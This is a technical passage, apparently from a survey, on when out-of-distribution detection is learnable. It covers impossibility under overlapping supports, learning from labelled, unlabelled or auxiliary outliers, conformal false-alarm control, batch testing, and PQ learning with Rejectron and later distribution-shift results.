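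In two or more dimensions the method can fail completely. Let P put 99% of its probability uniformly on the edge of a disc and the rest inside. The convex hull of a finite sample touches the edge only at the training inputs, so the detector rejects at least 99% of ordinary inputs. No other learner can guarantee success either. Cut off a thin slice at the edge, rescale the rest of P, and put the outliers on the missing arc. The learner almost never notices that the slice is gone, as in the proof for the interval. (Garov and Chaudhuri's version moves the slice's probability to a point outside the disc, which makes the support non-convex. Rescaling avoids this.)

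If P also has a density, it gives probability zero to the edge of its support, so the convex hull of the sample covers nearly all of P's probability mass once the sample is large enough. Detection is then non-uniformly learnable. It is still not uniformly learnable, even with a bound on the diameter, because P can concentrate near the corners of a polygon with very many corners, and the convex hull of the sampled corners excludes all the others.

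| Known in addition to disjoint supports | No bound on the support of P | Known maximum diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Gap of more than τ | Non-uniformly | Uniformly |
| Hölder-continuous density of P or of Q | Non-uniformly | Uniformly |
| Convex support of P, one dimension | Uniformly | Uniformly |
| Convex support of P, two or more dimensions | Not learnable | Not learnable |
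| Convex support and density of P, two or more dimensions | Non-uniformly | Non-uniformly |

The positive results also hold for the AUC. A detector that scores accepted inputs 1 and rejected inputs 0 has an AUC of one minus half the sum of its two error rates, so its AUC tends to 1 as both rates tend to 0.

### Far and near outliers

Researchers often distinguish far outliers, which differ from ordinary inputs in both content and style, from near outliers, which resemble them. Fang and colleagues define far outliers as those whose support is separated from that of the ordinary data by a gap of more than τ. In one of their examples, the ordinary data are CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the outliers are handwritten digits. They note that a detector based on the distance to the nearest training inputs is consistent for far outliers if the input space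 is closed and bounded. They suspect that the supports overlap in some tasks with near outliers, such as photographs from the 100 classes of the related collection CIFAR-100, and they leave open whether detecting near outliers is feasible.

Garov and Chaudhuri's smoothness results partly answer this question, since they allow outliers arbitrarily close to ordinary inputs as long as the supports remain disjoint. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have favourable properties of this kind. That is plausible, but the guarantees require the learner to know the value of τ, or the values of C and γ, in advance. If an engineer assumes a gap of 5 between digits and letters when the true gap is 2, the balls around the digits may contain letters, and the miss rate is no longer guaranteed to be zero. The engineer cannot discover the mistake from the training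 sample, because the size of the gap depends on where the letters are.

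## How far do sample outliers remove the impossibility?

An engineer whose training data include some outliers, such as letters among digits, can estimate a detector's miss rate directly. The impossibility theorems do not apply here, because they assume that every training input comes from the in-distribution P. How much the outliers help depends on whether they are labelled and whether they come from the same distribution Q as the outliers at test time.

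### Labelled outliers from Q

Suppose the engineer has n inputs from P and n from Q, all labelled, and knows the outlier share α. Detection is then binary classification. For each rule in the hypothesis space, the learner computes the fraction of ordinary inputs the rule rejects and the fraction of outliers it accepts. It weights these fractions by 1 − α and α respectively, adds them, and returns the rule with the lowest total.

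Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average strays from its expected value. For a finite space of |H| rules, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured error rate is within t of the true one, where

t = √( ln(4|H|/δ) / (2n) )

The measured risk of every rule is then also within t of its true risk, so the excess risk of the returned rule is at most 2t. This bound tends to zero as n grows, however much P and Q overlap. For 1,000 rules, an excess risk of 1% and a δ of 5%, about 226,000 inputs of each kind are enough. In the counting argument for supervised learning, 991 examples were enough because one rule was assumed to be perfect. For an infinite space of VC dimension d, t is of order √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

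If the hypothesis space contains the oracle's rule, only the Bayes error remains. For the bell curves N(θ, 1) and N(θ + 2, 1), each equally likely, the learner can put its threshold halfway between the two sample averages. With 100 labelled inputs of each kind, its expected risk is about 0.0006 above the Bayes error of 0.159. This method requires no prior knowledge of how far apart the means are or which side the outliers are on.

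The effect is larger when the worst-case outlier distribution was the main obstacle. In the construction with a hundred cells, where each possible Q is P restricted to one cell, a single labelled outlier reveals the cell and lowers the best guaranteed risk at α = 1/2 from 0.5 to 0.005.

Labelled outliers are not always enough to estimate α. If the engineer collects them separately, their number can't be used to estimate how often outliers will turn up in deployment, and a learner that lacks only α still fails when P and Q overlap. Labelling a random sample of deployment inputs avoids this problem, because the fraction of outliers in the sample estimates α. But if one input in a thousand is an outlier, someone has to label about 100,000 inputs to find a hundred outliers.

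### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

Recording the inputs that a deployed system receives is much cheaper than labelling them. Let π be the share of outliers among the recorded inputs, which may differ from the share α at test time. The density of the recorded inputs is (1 − π)p + πq, and dividing it by p gives

mixture density / p = (1 − π) + π · q/p

Blanchard and colleagues base their method on this identity. As long as π is positive, the left-hand side increases with q/p, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. A learner can estimate the left-hand side by training a classifier to distinguish the clean sample from the mixture. With enough data, it can approach the best AUC without outlier labels and without knowing π or α.

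The three shapes from the toy version of digits and letters show how this works when one recorded image in ten is a letter.

| Shape | P | Q | q/p | Mixture (π = 0.1) | Mixture / P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Stroke | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Fork | 0 | 0.8 | infinite | 0.08 | infinite |

The order is the same in both ratio columns, but the difference between double loops and strokes shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, so the learner needs more data to detect it.

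The same factor of 1/π appears in the bounds that Blanchard and colleagues prove. They limit the false-alarm rate and look for the lowest miss rate within that limit. If the hypothesis space has VC dimension V and each sample contains n inputs, the excess miss rate is at most of order

(1/π) · √( (V · ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n )

The bound holds for any Q, including one that overlaps P. In ordinary classification, where the learner has labelled examples of both classes, unlabelled data improve such bounds slightly at best. Here, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the unlabelled data make the guarantee possible.

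Minimizing the detection risk still requires α. The best rule rejects an input when q/p exceeds (1 − α)/α. In terms of the ratio that the learner can estimate, the threshold is

(1 − π) + π · (1 − α)/α

or 2(1 − α) if the recorded inputs and the test inputs contain the same share of outliers. With α = 0.1 the threshold is 1.8, so the detector should accept strokes.

With an unlabelled sample, a learner can also detect outliers that look ordinary one at a time. With a hundred cells and π = 0.1, the cell that produces the outliers has probability 0.109 in the mixture, and every other cell has 0.009. Among 1,000 recorded inputs, about 109 come from that cell and about nine from each of the others. For the bell curves with an unknown side, an outlier share of 0.1 moves the mixture's average by 0.2 to the left or right. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the standard error of the difference in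 averages is about 0.05, so the learner almost never gets the side wrong.

All this depends on the mixture containing outliers. If π is zero, the classifier has to distinguish two samples from the same distribution, and in this case Blanchard and colleagues measured AUCs near one half. (They suggest adding a few uniformly distributed points as artificial outliers, so that the detector falls back on rejecting inputs with a low density.)

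### A guaranteed detection rate

Sometimes catching outliers matters more than minimizing the overall risk. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that identifies insects in freshwater samples. Some specimens belong to species missing from the training data, and the biologists want an alarm for, say, 95% of these specimens. They have a clean sample and an unlabelled mixture, and they know from experience roughly what share α of the mixture is outliers.

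The method works with any score that is meant to be higher for more unusual inputs. Let F_P(s), F_Q(s) and F_mix(s) be the probabilities that an ordinary input, an outlier and an input from the mixture have a score of at most s. Since F_mix is a weighted average of the other two,

F_Q(s) = ( F_mix(s) − (1 − α) · F_P(s) ) / α

We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from the two samples. The method uses the highest threshold at which the estimated F_Q is at most 5%, which keeps false alarms as low as possible for this score.

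With n inputs in each sample, the true miss rate exceeds the 5% target by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the scores have continuous distributions and

n > ½ · ln( 2 / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ) · ( (2 − α) / (αε) )²

When ε and δ are both 5%, each sample needs about 7,900 inputs if outliers make up half of the mixture, 315,000 if they make up 10%, and 35 million if they make up 1%.

The guarantee holds no matter how much P and Q overlap or how poor the score is, because it does not limit false alarms. If outliers and ordinary inputs have the same distribution of scores, the method catches 95% of the outliers by rejecting 95% of all inputs.

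Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated normal data in nine dimensions, with three or four coordinates of each outlier shifted by 3. The target was to catch 98% of outliers. With an outlier share of 1%, the method caught 71% when each sample had 100 inputs and 93% when each had 10,000. With an outlier share of 50% and 10,000 inputs, it caught 97.9%. On six standard datasets with a target of 95%, the false-alarm rate was between 3.6% and 26.9%. The rate was higher on MNIST, where the digits 1, 3 and 7 were ordinary inputs and the other digits were outliers.

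An upper bound on α is enough for the guarantee if outliers tend to have higher scores than ordinary inputs, but a loose bound can cause many more false alarms. In the experiments, overestimating α by at most 0.01 raised the detection rate by one to five percentage points and the false-alarm rate by up to 33.6 points. With an upper bound of 1, the method rejects the most unusual 95% of the mixture.

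The share of outliers may change after training, but future outliers must still come from the same distribution Q as those in training. Liu and colleagues write that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary.

### Neural networks trained on mixtures

In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) extend the impossibility theorem to systems that classify ordinary inputs and may decline to answer. They prove that no learner can reliably find a near-optimal system from ordinary data alone, unless every candidate system uses the same rule for declining. They then give the learner an unlabelled mixture and train a classifier to distinguish it from the clean sample. They solve the identity above for q/p to estimate it from the classifier's output.

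The conversion requires π, which the method estimates together with the classifier's other parameters. That estimate is possible only if Q is not itself a mixture that contains P. The classifier must also be able to represent the ratio, which it can do exactly if the features of ordinary inputs and outliers follow normal distributions with the same covariance. Franc and colleagues choose the threshold so that a fixed fraction of ordinary inputs passes, so the method doesn't need the outlier share at test time.

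The experiments used ImageNet photographs as ordinary data and five collections of outliers, each with separate images for the mixture and for testing. Outliers made up half of each mixture. The error measure is the average of the miss rate and the classification error on accepted ordinary images, taken over all possible acceptance rates. Across the five collections, the error averaged 5.8%, compared with 10.5% for the best earlier scores listed for each collection. Training on clean, labelled outliers instead of the mixture gave 6.1%, so the lack of labels did no measurable harm.

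Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first try to pick the outliers out of the mixture. They train a classifier on labelled ordinary images and treat its prediction for each mixture image as correct. For each mixture image, they compute the gradient of the loss (how the loss would change with the network's weights) and subtract the average gradient on ordinary images. They find the direction along which the resulting vectors extend furthest overall and flag the images whose vectors lie far along it. Finally, they train a second classifier to separate the ordinary images from the flagged ones.

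Du and colleagues evaluated their method with CIFAR-100 as ordinary data and mixtures in which a tenth of the images were outliers from the collection later used for testing. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it missed 1.9% of outliers on average over five collections. The best method trained on ordinary images alone missed 42.8%, and an earlier method for mixtures, from *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022), missed 7.8%. The task is harder when the outliers resemble the ordinary data. With CIFAR-10 as ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, Du and colleagues' method missed 24.5%.

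The flagging step doesn't have to be very accurate. With photographs of textures as outliers, it flagged 70% of the outliers and 3.7% of the ordinary images in the mixture. Because ordinary images were nine times as common, they made up about a third of the flagged set. The final detector still missed only 5.7% of the textures. This may be because adding ordinary images at random to a sample of outliers does not change the best ranking, which follows from Blanchard and colleagues' identity.

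Du and colleagues also state error bounds for the flagging step, but the proof contains a mistake. Let ζ be a lower bound on the distance between the average gradients on P and on the mixture. The theorem implies that if the first classifier can reach zero loss on ordinary data and ζ is at least 1.011 · √π, the flagging step's false-alarm and miss rates both tend to zero. That is impossible when P and Q overlap, because the two error rates of any rule add up to at least 1 − TV. The condition on ζ does not exclude overlap. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies ζ by the same constant without changing the images, so a large enough constant satisfies the condition whenever ζ is positive.

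The proof divides the outliers' scores by their maximum possible value but does not divide the bound on their mean score by that value. When this is corrected, the bound on the miss rate approaches zero only if nearly all outliers score close to the maximum. The experimental results do not depend on the theorem.

### Outliers from another distribution

Often an engineer has no sample from Q at all and trains on outliers from somewhere else. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced this approach as outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). The network minimizes

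average loss on ordinary inputs + λ · average outlier loss on auxiliary inputs

where λ sets the weight of the second term. For a classifier, the outlier loss is lowest when the softmax spreads its confidence evenly over the classes. The auxiliary outliers did not include the test outliers, and the detectors nevertheless worked on unseen distributions. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists improvements for image classifiers, language tasks and models that estimate densities. Another success is the digit classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with natural images as outliers, which separated letters from digits better than a normally trained one.

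Nothing guarantees such a success for an arbitrary Q. The ordinary and auxiliary samples don't depend on the test-time outliers, so the learner again rejects an input x with the same probability ρ(x) for every Q.

Suppose the auxiliary outliers come from j of the m cells, and the detector rejects every input in those cells. Its false-alarm rate is j/m, and it catches no outliers from the other cells. If j is 20 and m is 100, rejecting a fifth of all inputs at random would have the same false-alarm rate but catch a fifth of the outliers from the 80 unseen cells. The detector could also reject a fraction u of the ordinary inputs in the unseen cells. Its detection rate, averaged over those cells, would be u, but its false-alarm rate would be u + (1 − u) · j/m, which exceeds u for any u below 1.

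Training on auxiliary outliers can make a detector much worse than training without them. If the auxiliary outliers come from N(θ + 2, 1) and the test outliers from N(θ − 2, 1), the ranking that best detects the auxiliary outliers has an AUC of 0.079 on the test outliers, compared with 0.855 for ranking by distance from θ.

### Covering the test outliers

A detector's performance on auxiliary outliers transfers to test outliers if the test outliers' density q is at most K times the auxiliary density a everywhere. The detector's miss rate on Q is then at most K times its miss rate on the auxiliary outliers. If K is 10 and the detector misses 0.5% of auxiliary outliers, it misses at most 5% of test outliers.

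To be useful, the auxiliary distribution must cover Q and be easy to separate from P. Katz-Samuels and colleagues criticize earlier methods for assuming that this separation is complete. The two requirements conflict in the cell construction, because auxiliary outliers spread evenly over all the cells cover every possible Q with K = m but have the same distribution as P.

The condition also limits how much overlap the test outliers can have. If a detector has false-alarm rate f and misses a share b of the auxiliary outliers, its two error rates on P and Q add up to at most f + K · b. Since they also add up to at least 1 − TV(P, Q),

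1 − TV(P, Q) ≤ f + K · b

A strong guarantee of this kind is therefore available only for test outliers that hardly overlap the ordinary data.

Two of Du and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-10 give an idea of how much a mismatch between the outliers in the mixture and the test outliers worsens detection in practice. The mixture's outliers came from the same collection as the test outliers in one experiment and from a set of 300,000 miscellaneous images in the other. The table's last column gives results for a nearest-neighbour method trained without outliers. All figures are miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

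| Test outliers | Same collection in the mixture | Miscellaneous images in the mixture | No outliers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.02% | 4.94% | 2.99% |
| Places | 2.57% | 14.76% | 24.69% |
| Scenes, cropped | 0.07% | 2.73% | 2.95% |
| Scenes, resized | 0.01% | 3.46% | 11.22% |
| Textures | 0.90% | 11.60% | 9.65% |
| Average | 0.71% | 7.50% | 10.30% |

The miscellaneous images helped on average, but the miss rate was about ten times as high as with matching outliers. On house numbers and textures, the method that used no outliers did better. (The networks in the middle column trained for half as many passes through the data as those in the column before, so the comparison is not exact.)

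Even a change in how outlier images are processed can affect detection. With CIFAR-100 as ordinary data, Du and colleagues used cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers in the mixture and resized ones for testing. The detector missed 43.1% of the test outliers. When the cropped and resized photographs were swapped, it missed 19.3%.

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tries to generate better auxiliary outliers from ordinary photographs. A language model that accepts images lists what a photograph contains besides its main subject, such as the bamboo and railing around a panda. An image generator then gradually replaces the panda with these things. An existing detector's score guides the changes so that the result counts as an outlier but stays close to the original. Li and colleagues used such images to fine-tune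 CLIP, a network that matches images with text. With ImageNet as ordinary data and other image collections as test outliers, they report an AUC 2.80% higher than existing methods and a miss rate 11.13% lower at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Instead of using a sample from Q, this approach assumes that outliers look like ordinary photographs without their usual subject. That assumption is reasonable for a photograph of bamboo with no panda, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for images from a faulty camera.

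Outliers that match Q today may not match it later. In the insect survey, the guarantee covers unknown species in the proportions found in the mixture. If a new species arrives the following year, Q changes, and the old threshold may miss every specimen of it. The biologists would then need to collect a new mixture with enough specimens of the new species to affect the distribution of scores.

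## Which other goals can be reached despite overlap?

The impossibility theorems use the detection risk or the AUC to measure success, and both count every accepted outlier as a mistake. An engineer with no sample of outliers may settle for keeping false alarms rare, recognizing whole batches of outliers, or ensuring that accepted outliers do no harm. Overlap between P and Q doesn't rule out any of these goals, but each leaves out something that the detection risk includes.

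### Limiting false alarms

The false-alarm rate depends only on P, so ordinary inputs are enough to control it. Take any score r that is meant to be higher for more ordinary inputs, and set aside n ordinary inputs X₁, …, Xₙ that played no part in choosing the score. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

u(x) = ( 1 + number of i with r(Xᵢ) ≤ r(x) ) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x if u(x) is at most a chosen level t. If x comes from P, its score and the other n scores are independent draws from one distribution, so x is equally likely to have any rank among them. The probability that u(x) ≤ t is therefore at most t, and ties can only make it smaller. This bound holds for any P, any sample size and any score. Bates, Candès and colleagues study this method for outlier detection in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021).

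Suppose an engineer sets aside 99 digits, and a new image scores lower than all but three of them. Its p-value is 4/100, so a detector with t = 0.05 flags it. On average, the detector flags at most 5% of digits.

The method gives no guarantee about misses. With P = N(0, 1) and a score that decreases as the number grows, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags numbers above 1.645. It misses 36% of outliers from N(2, 1) and 99.99% of outliers from N(−2, 1). A detector that flags 5% of inputs at random meets the same guarantee, and so does one that flags nothing. El-Yaniv and Nisenson showed that flagging at random is the best strategy against an unrestricted adversary.

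Even the false-alarm guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples (the inputs set aside). With 99 digits and continuous scores, the detector's actual false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 44% of calibration samples. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for a stricter level that keeps the rate within its target with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 5% target and δ = 10%, that level is 2% with 99 calibration inputs and 4.1% with 999.

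The calibration sample must also contain no outliers. If five of the 99 images are letters that score lower than any digit, the detector never flags a digit, and it flags only letters that score about as low as those five. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that contamination often makes the method flag too few inputs in this way. But if the outliers in the sample score higher than the ordinary inputs, contamination can push the false-alarm rate above its target.

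If only 1% of inputs come from N(2, 1), about 89% of the alarms at the threshold 1.645 are false. With a batch of m inputs, an engineer can instead limit this proportion to a chosen level q, on average, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iq/m, and flags the i inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the expected proportion of ordinary inputs among those flagged is then at most q, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration sample. However, the procedure may flag nothing. With 99 calibration inputs, 1,000 new inputs and q = 0.1, it flags either at least 100 inputs or none, because no p-value can be below 0.01.

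### Batches from one source

Sometimes the engineer knows that several inputs share a source, such as a scanner that either works or is broken. The detector can then judge all k inputs together. If the inputs follow either N(0, 1) or N(2, 1), the average of k inputs has standard deviation 1/√k, so a threshold of 1 makes both error rates Φ(−√k). Nine inputs lower each error rate to 0.001, from 0.159 for one input.

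Since both error rates fall, the share of outlier batches also matters less. With nine inputs per batch, a threshold of 1 gives a risk of about 0.001 whatever that share is. The error rates also stay low when it is unknown which side of zero the outliers are on. A detector that rejects batches whose average is more than 1 from zero has a false-alarm rate of 0.3% and a miss rate of 0.1%.

Testing inputs in batches also works against the hundred outlier distributions that each fill one cell of P, against which no detector of single inputs can beat chance. Two inputs from the same outlier distribution always fall in the same cell, while two inputs from P do so only 1% of the time. A detector that rejects pairs sharing a cell therefore detects every outlier pair, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

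The detector classifies the batch as a whole, so it does not identify individual outliers. It also assumes that all inputs in a batch come from the same distribution. If only a tenth of them come from N(2, 1), the average moves by 0.2 instead of 2, and the detector needs roughly a hundred times as many inputs.

Fisher's test combines the conformal p-values in a batch by adding their logarithms, and it assumes that the p-values are independent. However, an unlucky calibration sample shifts all of them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues calculate that with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% and a large batch three times the size of the calibration sample, the true rate is 20.5%. The rate approaches 50% as the batch grows relative to the calibration sample. Using a corrected threshold brings the false-alarm rate back to its nominal level.

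*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a batch detector. It turns each input into a list of densities, computed at selected nodes of a probabilistic model, and averages these lists over the batch. It rejects the batch if this average is too far from the average under P. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so the detector can find smaller differences in larger batches. But if Q has the same average list as P, larger batches don't help the detector tell them apart.

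### Outliers that hide from batches

A different detector might catch that Q, but if the family of outlier distributions is large enough, no detector can catch them all. Divide the support of P into N pairs of cells, with all 2N cells equally probable under P. To construct Q, choose one cell at random from each pair, double its probability and set the other's to zero. The total variation distance between P and any such Q is 1/2.

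An engineer who knows Q can detect outliers from a small batch of inputs. A detector that rejects a batch of ten only when all ten inputs fall in doubled cells never misses an outlier batch, and its false-alarm rate is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that the engineer knows P and the pairs, but not which cells Q doubles. Each input is equally likely to fall in any pair, under both P and Q. If no two inputs fall in the same pair, each one is also equally likely to be in either cell of its pair, independently of the others. This holds under P by construction, and under Q because the doubled cells are chosen at random. Such a batch contains no evidence about whether it came from P or Q.

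There are k(k − 1)/2 ways to choose two inputs from the batch, and any two share a pair of cells with probability 1/N. The probability that at least two inputs share a pair is therefore at most k²/(2N). Averaged over all possible Q, a detector's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most this amount, so the same limit holds for at least one fixed Q. With N = 1,000,000 pairs of cells and k = 100 inputs, the limit is half a percentage point.

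A much larger batch works. The detector accepts a batch only if two of its inputs fall in opposite cells of the same pair, which never happens under Q. With k inputs and N pairs, its false-alarm rate is about e^(−k²/(4N)) when k is much smaller than N. For 5,000 inputs and a million pairs, that is 0.2%. But if P has a density, we can divide it into any number of pairs, so no batch size is enough for every N.

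Statisticians know this limit from goodness-of-fit testing, which tests whether a sample comes from a stated distribution. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, credit Lucien Le Cam and Andrew Barron with showing that no test has more than trivial power against all densities beyond a given total variation distance from P. Barron (1989), in *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*, considered alternatives whose cell probabilities differ from P's by a fixed amount. Tests whose errors shrink exponentially with the sample size, uniformly over these alternatives, exist if the number of cells needed to hold nearly all of P grows in proportion to the sample size, but not if it grows faster. The paired cells fit this result because the exponent k²/(4N) grows in proportion to k only if N does too.

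With d cells, a batch of order √d is still enough to detect a fixed distance with useful power. Balakrishnan and Wasserman put the smallest distance detectable with k inputs at order d^(1/4)/√k. This rate cannot be improved when P is uniform, since detecting a distance of order ε then takes about √d/ε² inputs. The proof uses a milder version of the paired cells, which *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015) attributes to Paninski.

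Smoothness rules out such fine patterns. If P is uniform on the unit interval and the density of Q has a bounded slope, the smallest detectable distance shrinks as k^(−2/5), where k is the batch size. Detecting a distance a quarter as large takes a batch 32 times as large.

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that every test has power close to its false-alarm rate except against deviations in finitely many directions. Suppose P produces 1,000 independent standard normal measurements, and Q shifts one of them by 2. A test of one particular measurement detects a shift in it 64% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If any measurement might be the shifted one, Janssen's inequality implies that no test with that false-alarm rate can guarantee a detection rate above about 10%. For a suitable family of distributions, the same limit holds at every sample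 size k if the deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√k. Janssen therefore recommends choosing a test according to which deviations matter most.

### Counting only harmful errors

Detection is often a means to correct classification. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that an outlier far from any class boundary, in a region where P is also dense, may be easy to classify. Accepting it does no damage, but the detection risk still counts it as an error. They suggest loss functions that reflect how hard an outlier is to classify.

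Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, had already developed a theory with such a goal, called PQ learning. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, the distribution of test inputs, which may itself be a mixture that includes P. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs to accept. If f(x) is the correct label of x, two probabilities must be small:

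rejection rate on P = P(x is not in S)

harmful error on Q = Q(x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x))

Overlap causes no difficulty here, because the theory assumes that f is the same for both distributions. An input that could have come from either distribution has the same correct label either way, so the learner does not need to guess which one it came from. If P and Q are identical, the learner can accept every input and classify as usual.

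The definition does not limit the rejection rate on Q, because the learner may have to reject inputs unlike any it has seen. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this rate exceeds the rejection rate on P by at most TV(P, Q), so more overlap tightens the bound. When P and Q are disjoint, the learner can reject every test input and still satisfy the bound.

### Why the learner needs test inputs

Any classifier trained on P may misclassify a few inputs, and the test distribution Q can concentrate on one of them. Without test inputs, the learner cannot know which one. Suppose the correct label is positive inside an unknown interval and negative outside it, and all the training inputs are negative. The interval may lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. To avoid errors for every Q, a learner would have to reject all the gaps, and so nearly every new input.

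With 1,000 unlabelled test inputs, the learner can reject the gaps that contain more than ten of them and answer "negative" everywhere else. The unknown interval contains no training inputs, so it fits inside one gap. If the learner accepts that gap, it makes at most ten errors, or 1%. It rejects at most 90 gaps, and with 100,000 training inputs, even the 90 widest gaps together almost always contain less than 1% of P.

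Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of classifiers with finite VC dimension d. It first chooses a classifier h that fits the training labels. It then looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs that Rejectron still accepts. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier remains.

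The correct rule f is one of the candidates, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs that are still accepted, the search could choose f and would not stop. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so the algorithm runs for fewer than 1/ε rounds, which keeps the accepted region simple. Because the algorithm also never rejects a training input, this region contains nearly all of P, by a VC argument.

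With n inputs from each distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate on P is at most ε* and the harmful error on Q is at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √( 8d · ln(2n) / n ) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

For intervals, d is 2, so with 100,000 inputs from each distribution and a δ of 5%, the two bounds are 4.5% and 8.9% for every P and Q. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds shrink at a rate of √(d/n), which is slower than the d/n rate of ordinary learning when a perfect rule exists. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate.

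One experiment used a simplified version of the method on eight lowercase handwritten letters from EMNIST. Half the images in one test set were capitals, and half the images in another were near-identical copies of letters that the classifier had misread. For a suitable threshold, the method had low error on both sets while rejecting few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain without seeing test inputs, did well on the capitals but failed on the copies of misread letters.

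Assuming a fixed f excludes some of the errors that detectors are meant to prevent. If a digit reader receives a stroke that could be a 1 or an l, the correct response depends on who wrote it and why, so no single f covers both cases. Even if the assumption fails only slightly, so that the best rule in the class has an error of up to 1% on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the rejection rate and the harmful error are both below 3.5%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using abstention as a substitute for representative data when classifying people, because the system may reject some groups much more often than others.

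### Learning under arbitrary shift since 2020

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting classifier in the class, and for many classes no efficient way to do this is known. Later work has focused on computing time. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares PQ learning with testable learning under distribution shift (TDS learning), which dates from 2024. A TDS learner either rejects the whole test set or returns a classifier that is accurate on it, and it must accept the test set if P and Q are identical.

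Klivans and colleagues prove that an efficient TDS learner can be converted into an efficient PQ learner when P is arbitrary. This holds even though a TDS learner only accepts or rejects a whole test set, which seems easier than choosing which inputs to reject. If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier is good enough. If it rejects, it has distinguished samples of P from samples of Q, and the conversion turns this into a weak rule for telling which distribution a single input came from. Combining such rules divides the inputs into regions where either the TDS learner accepts or nearly all the probability comes from one distribution. The PQ learner rejects the regions where nearly all of it comes from Q.

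Known hardness results for PQ learning therefore apply to TDS learning too. When P is arbitrary, they apply even to half-spaces, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. These results concern computing time, so they do not contradict Rejectron's guarantee. Klivans and colleagues avoid this hardness by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

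Another way around the problem is to assume that P has a known, convenient form. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) does this, using low-degree polynomials to repeatedly remove regions where test inputs are much more common than training inputs. For logical formulas that join s groups of conditions with "or", over d uniformly random bits, the running time falls from about d^(√s) to d^(O(log² s)).

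Their guarantee also allows the correct labels to change between training and testing. Consider the rule in the class with the lowest combined error on the two distributions, and let λ_train and λ_test be its errors on each. Let e be the lowest training error of any rule in the class, and η the permitted rejection rate on P. The harmful error is then at most

λ_test + (λ_train + e)/η + ε

If λ_test is 1%, λ_train and e are each 0.1%, and the permitted rejection rate η is 5%, the bound is 5% plus ε. Halving η to 2.5% raises the bound to 9% plus ε.

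*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies selective prediction to imitation learning (learning to act from demonstrations) in environments whose dynamics may change arbitrarily. According to the paper, PQ learning avoids the hardness of arbitrary shift by abstaining.

### Making accepted inputs resemble P

Garov and Chaudhuri also propose the goal of making the accepted inputs as a whole have nearly the same distribution as P. The detector would accept ambiguous inputs at random, so it would not need to identify their source. They suggest an acceptance probability of α, but they must mean 1 − α, since otherwise a detector that faces 1% outliers would reject 99% of all inputs.

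If P, Q and α are known, this goal is attainable exactly, however much P and Q overlap. The detector accepts x with probability

(1 − α) p(x) / ( (1 − α) p(x) + α q(x) )

which is the probability that x is ordinary. Multiplying this by the density of test inputs gives (1 − α)p(x). The detector therefore accepts a fraction 1 − α of all inputs, and the accepted inputs have exactly the distribution P.

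For the three shapes with α = 0.1, the detector accepts every double loop, 94.7% of strokes and no forks. Its detection risk is 0.038, compared with 0.020 for a detector that accepts all strokes, because it rejects some strokes that are digits and still accepts most of those that are letters. About 2% of the accepted images are letters, and a digit reader will misread all of them.

A learner with only ordinary inputs cannot calculate these probabilities. Adding an unlabelled sample from deployment makes this possible if some inputs, such as double loops, are certain to be ordinary. The ratio of the mixture's density to p is lowest for those inputs, where it equals 1 − α. The acceptance probability for x is this minimum divided by the ratio at x.

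## Does high dimension make overlap rare?

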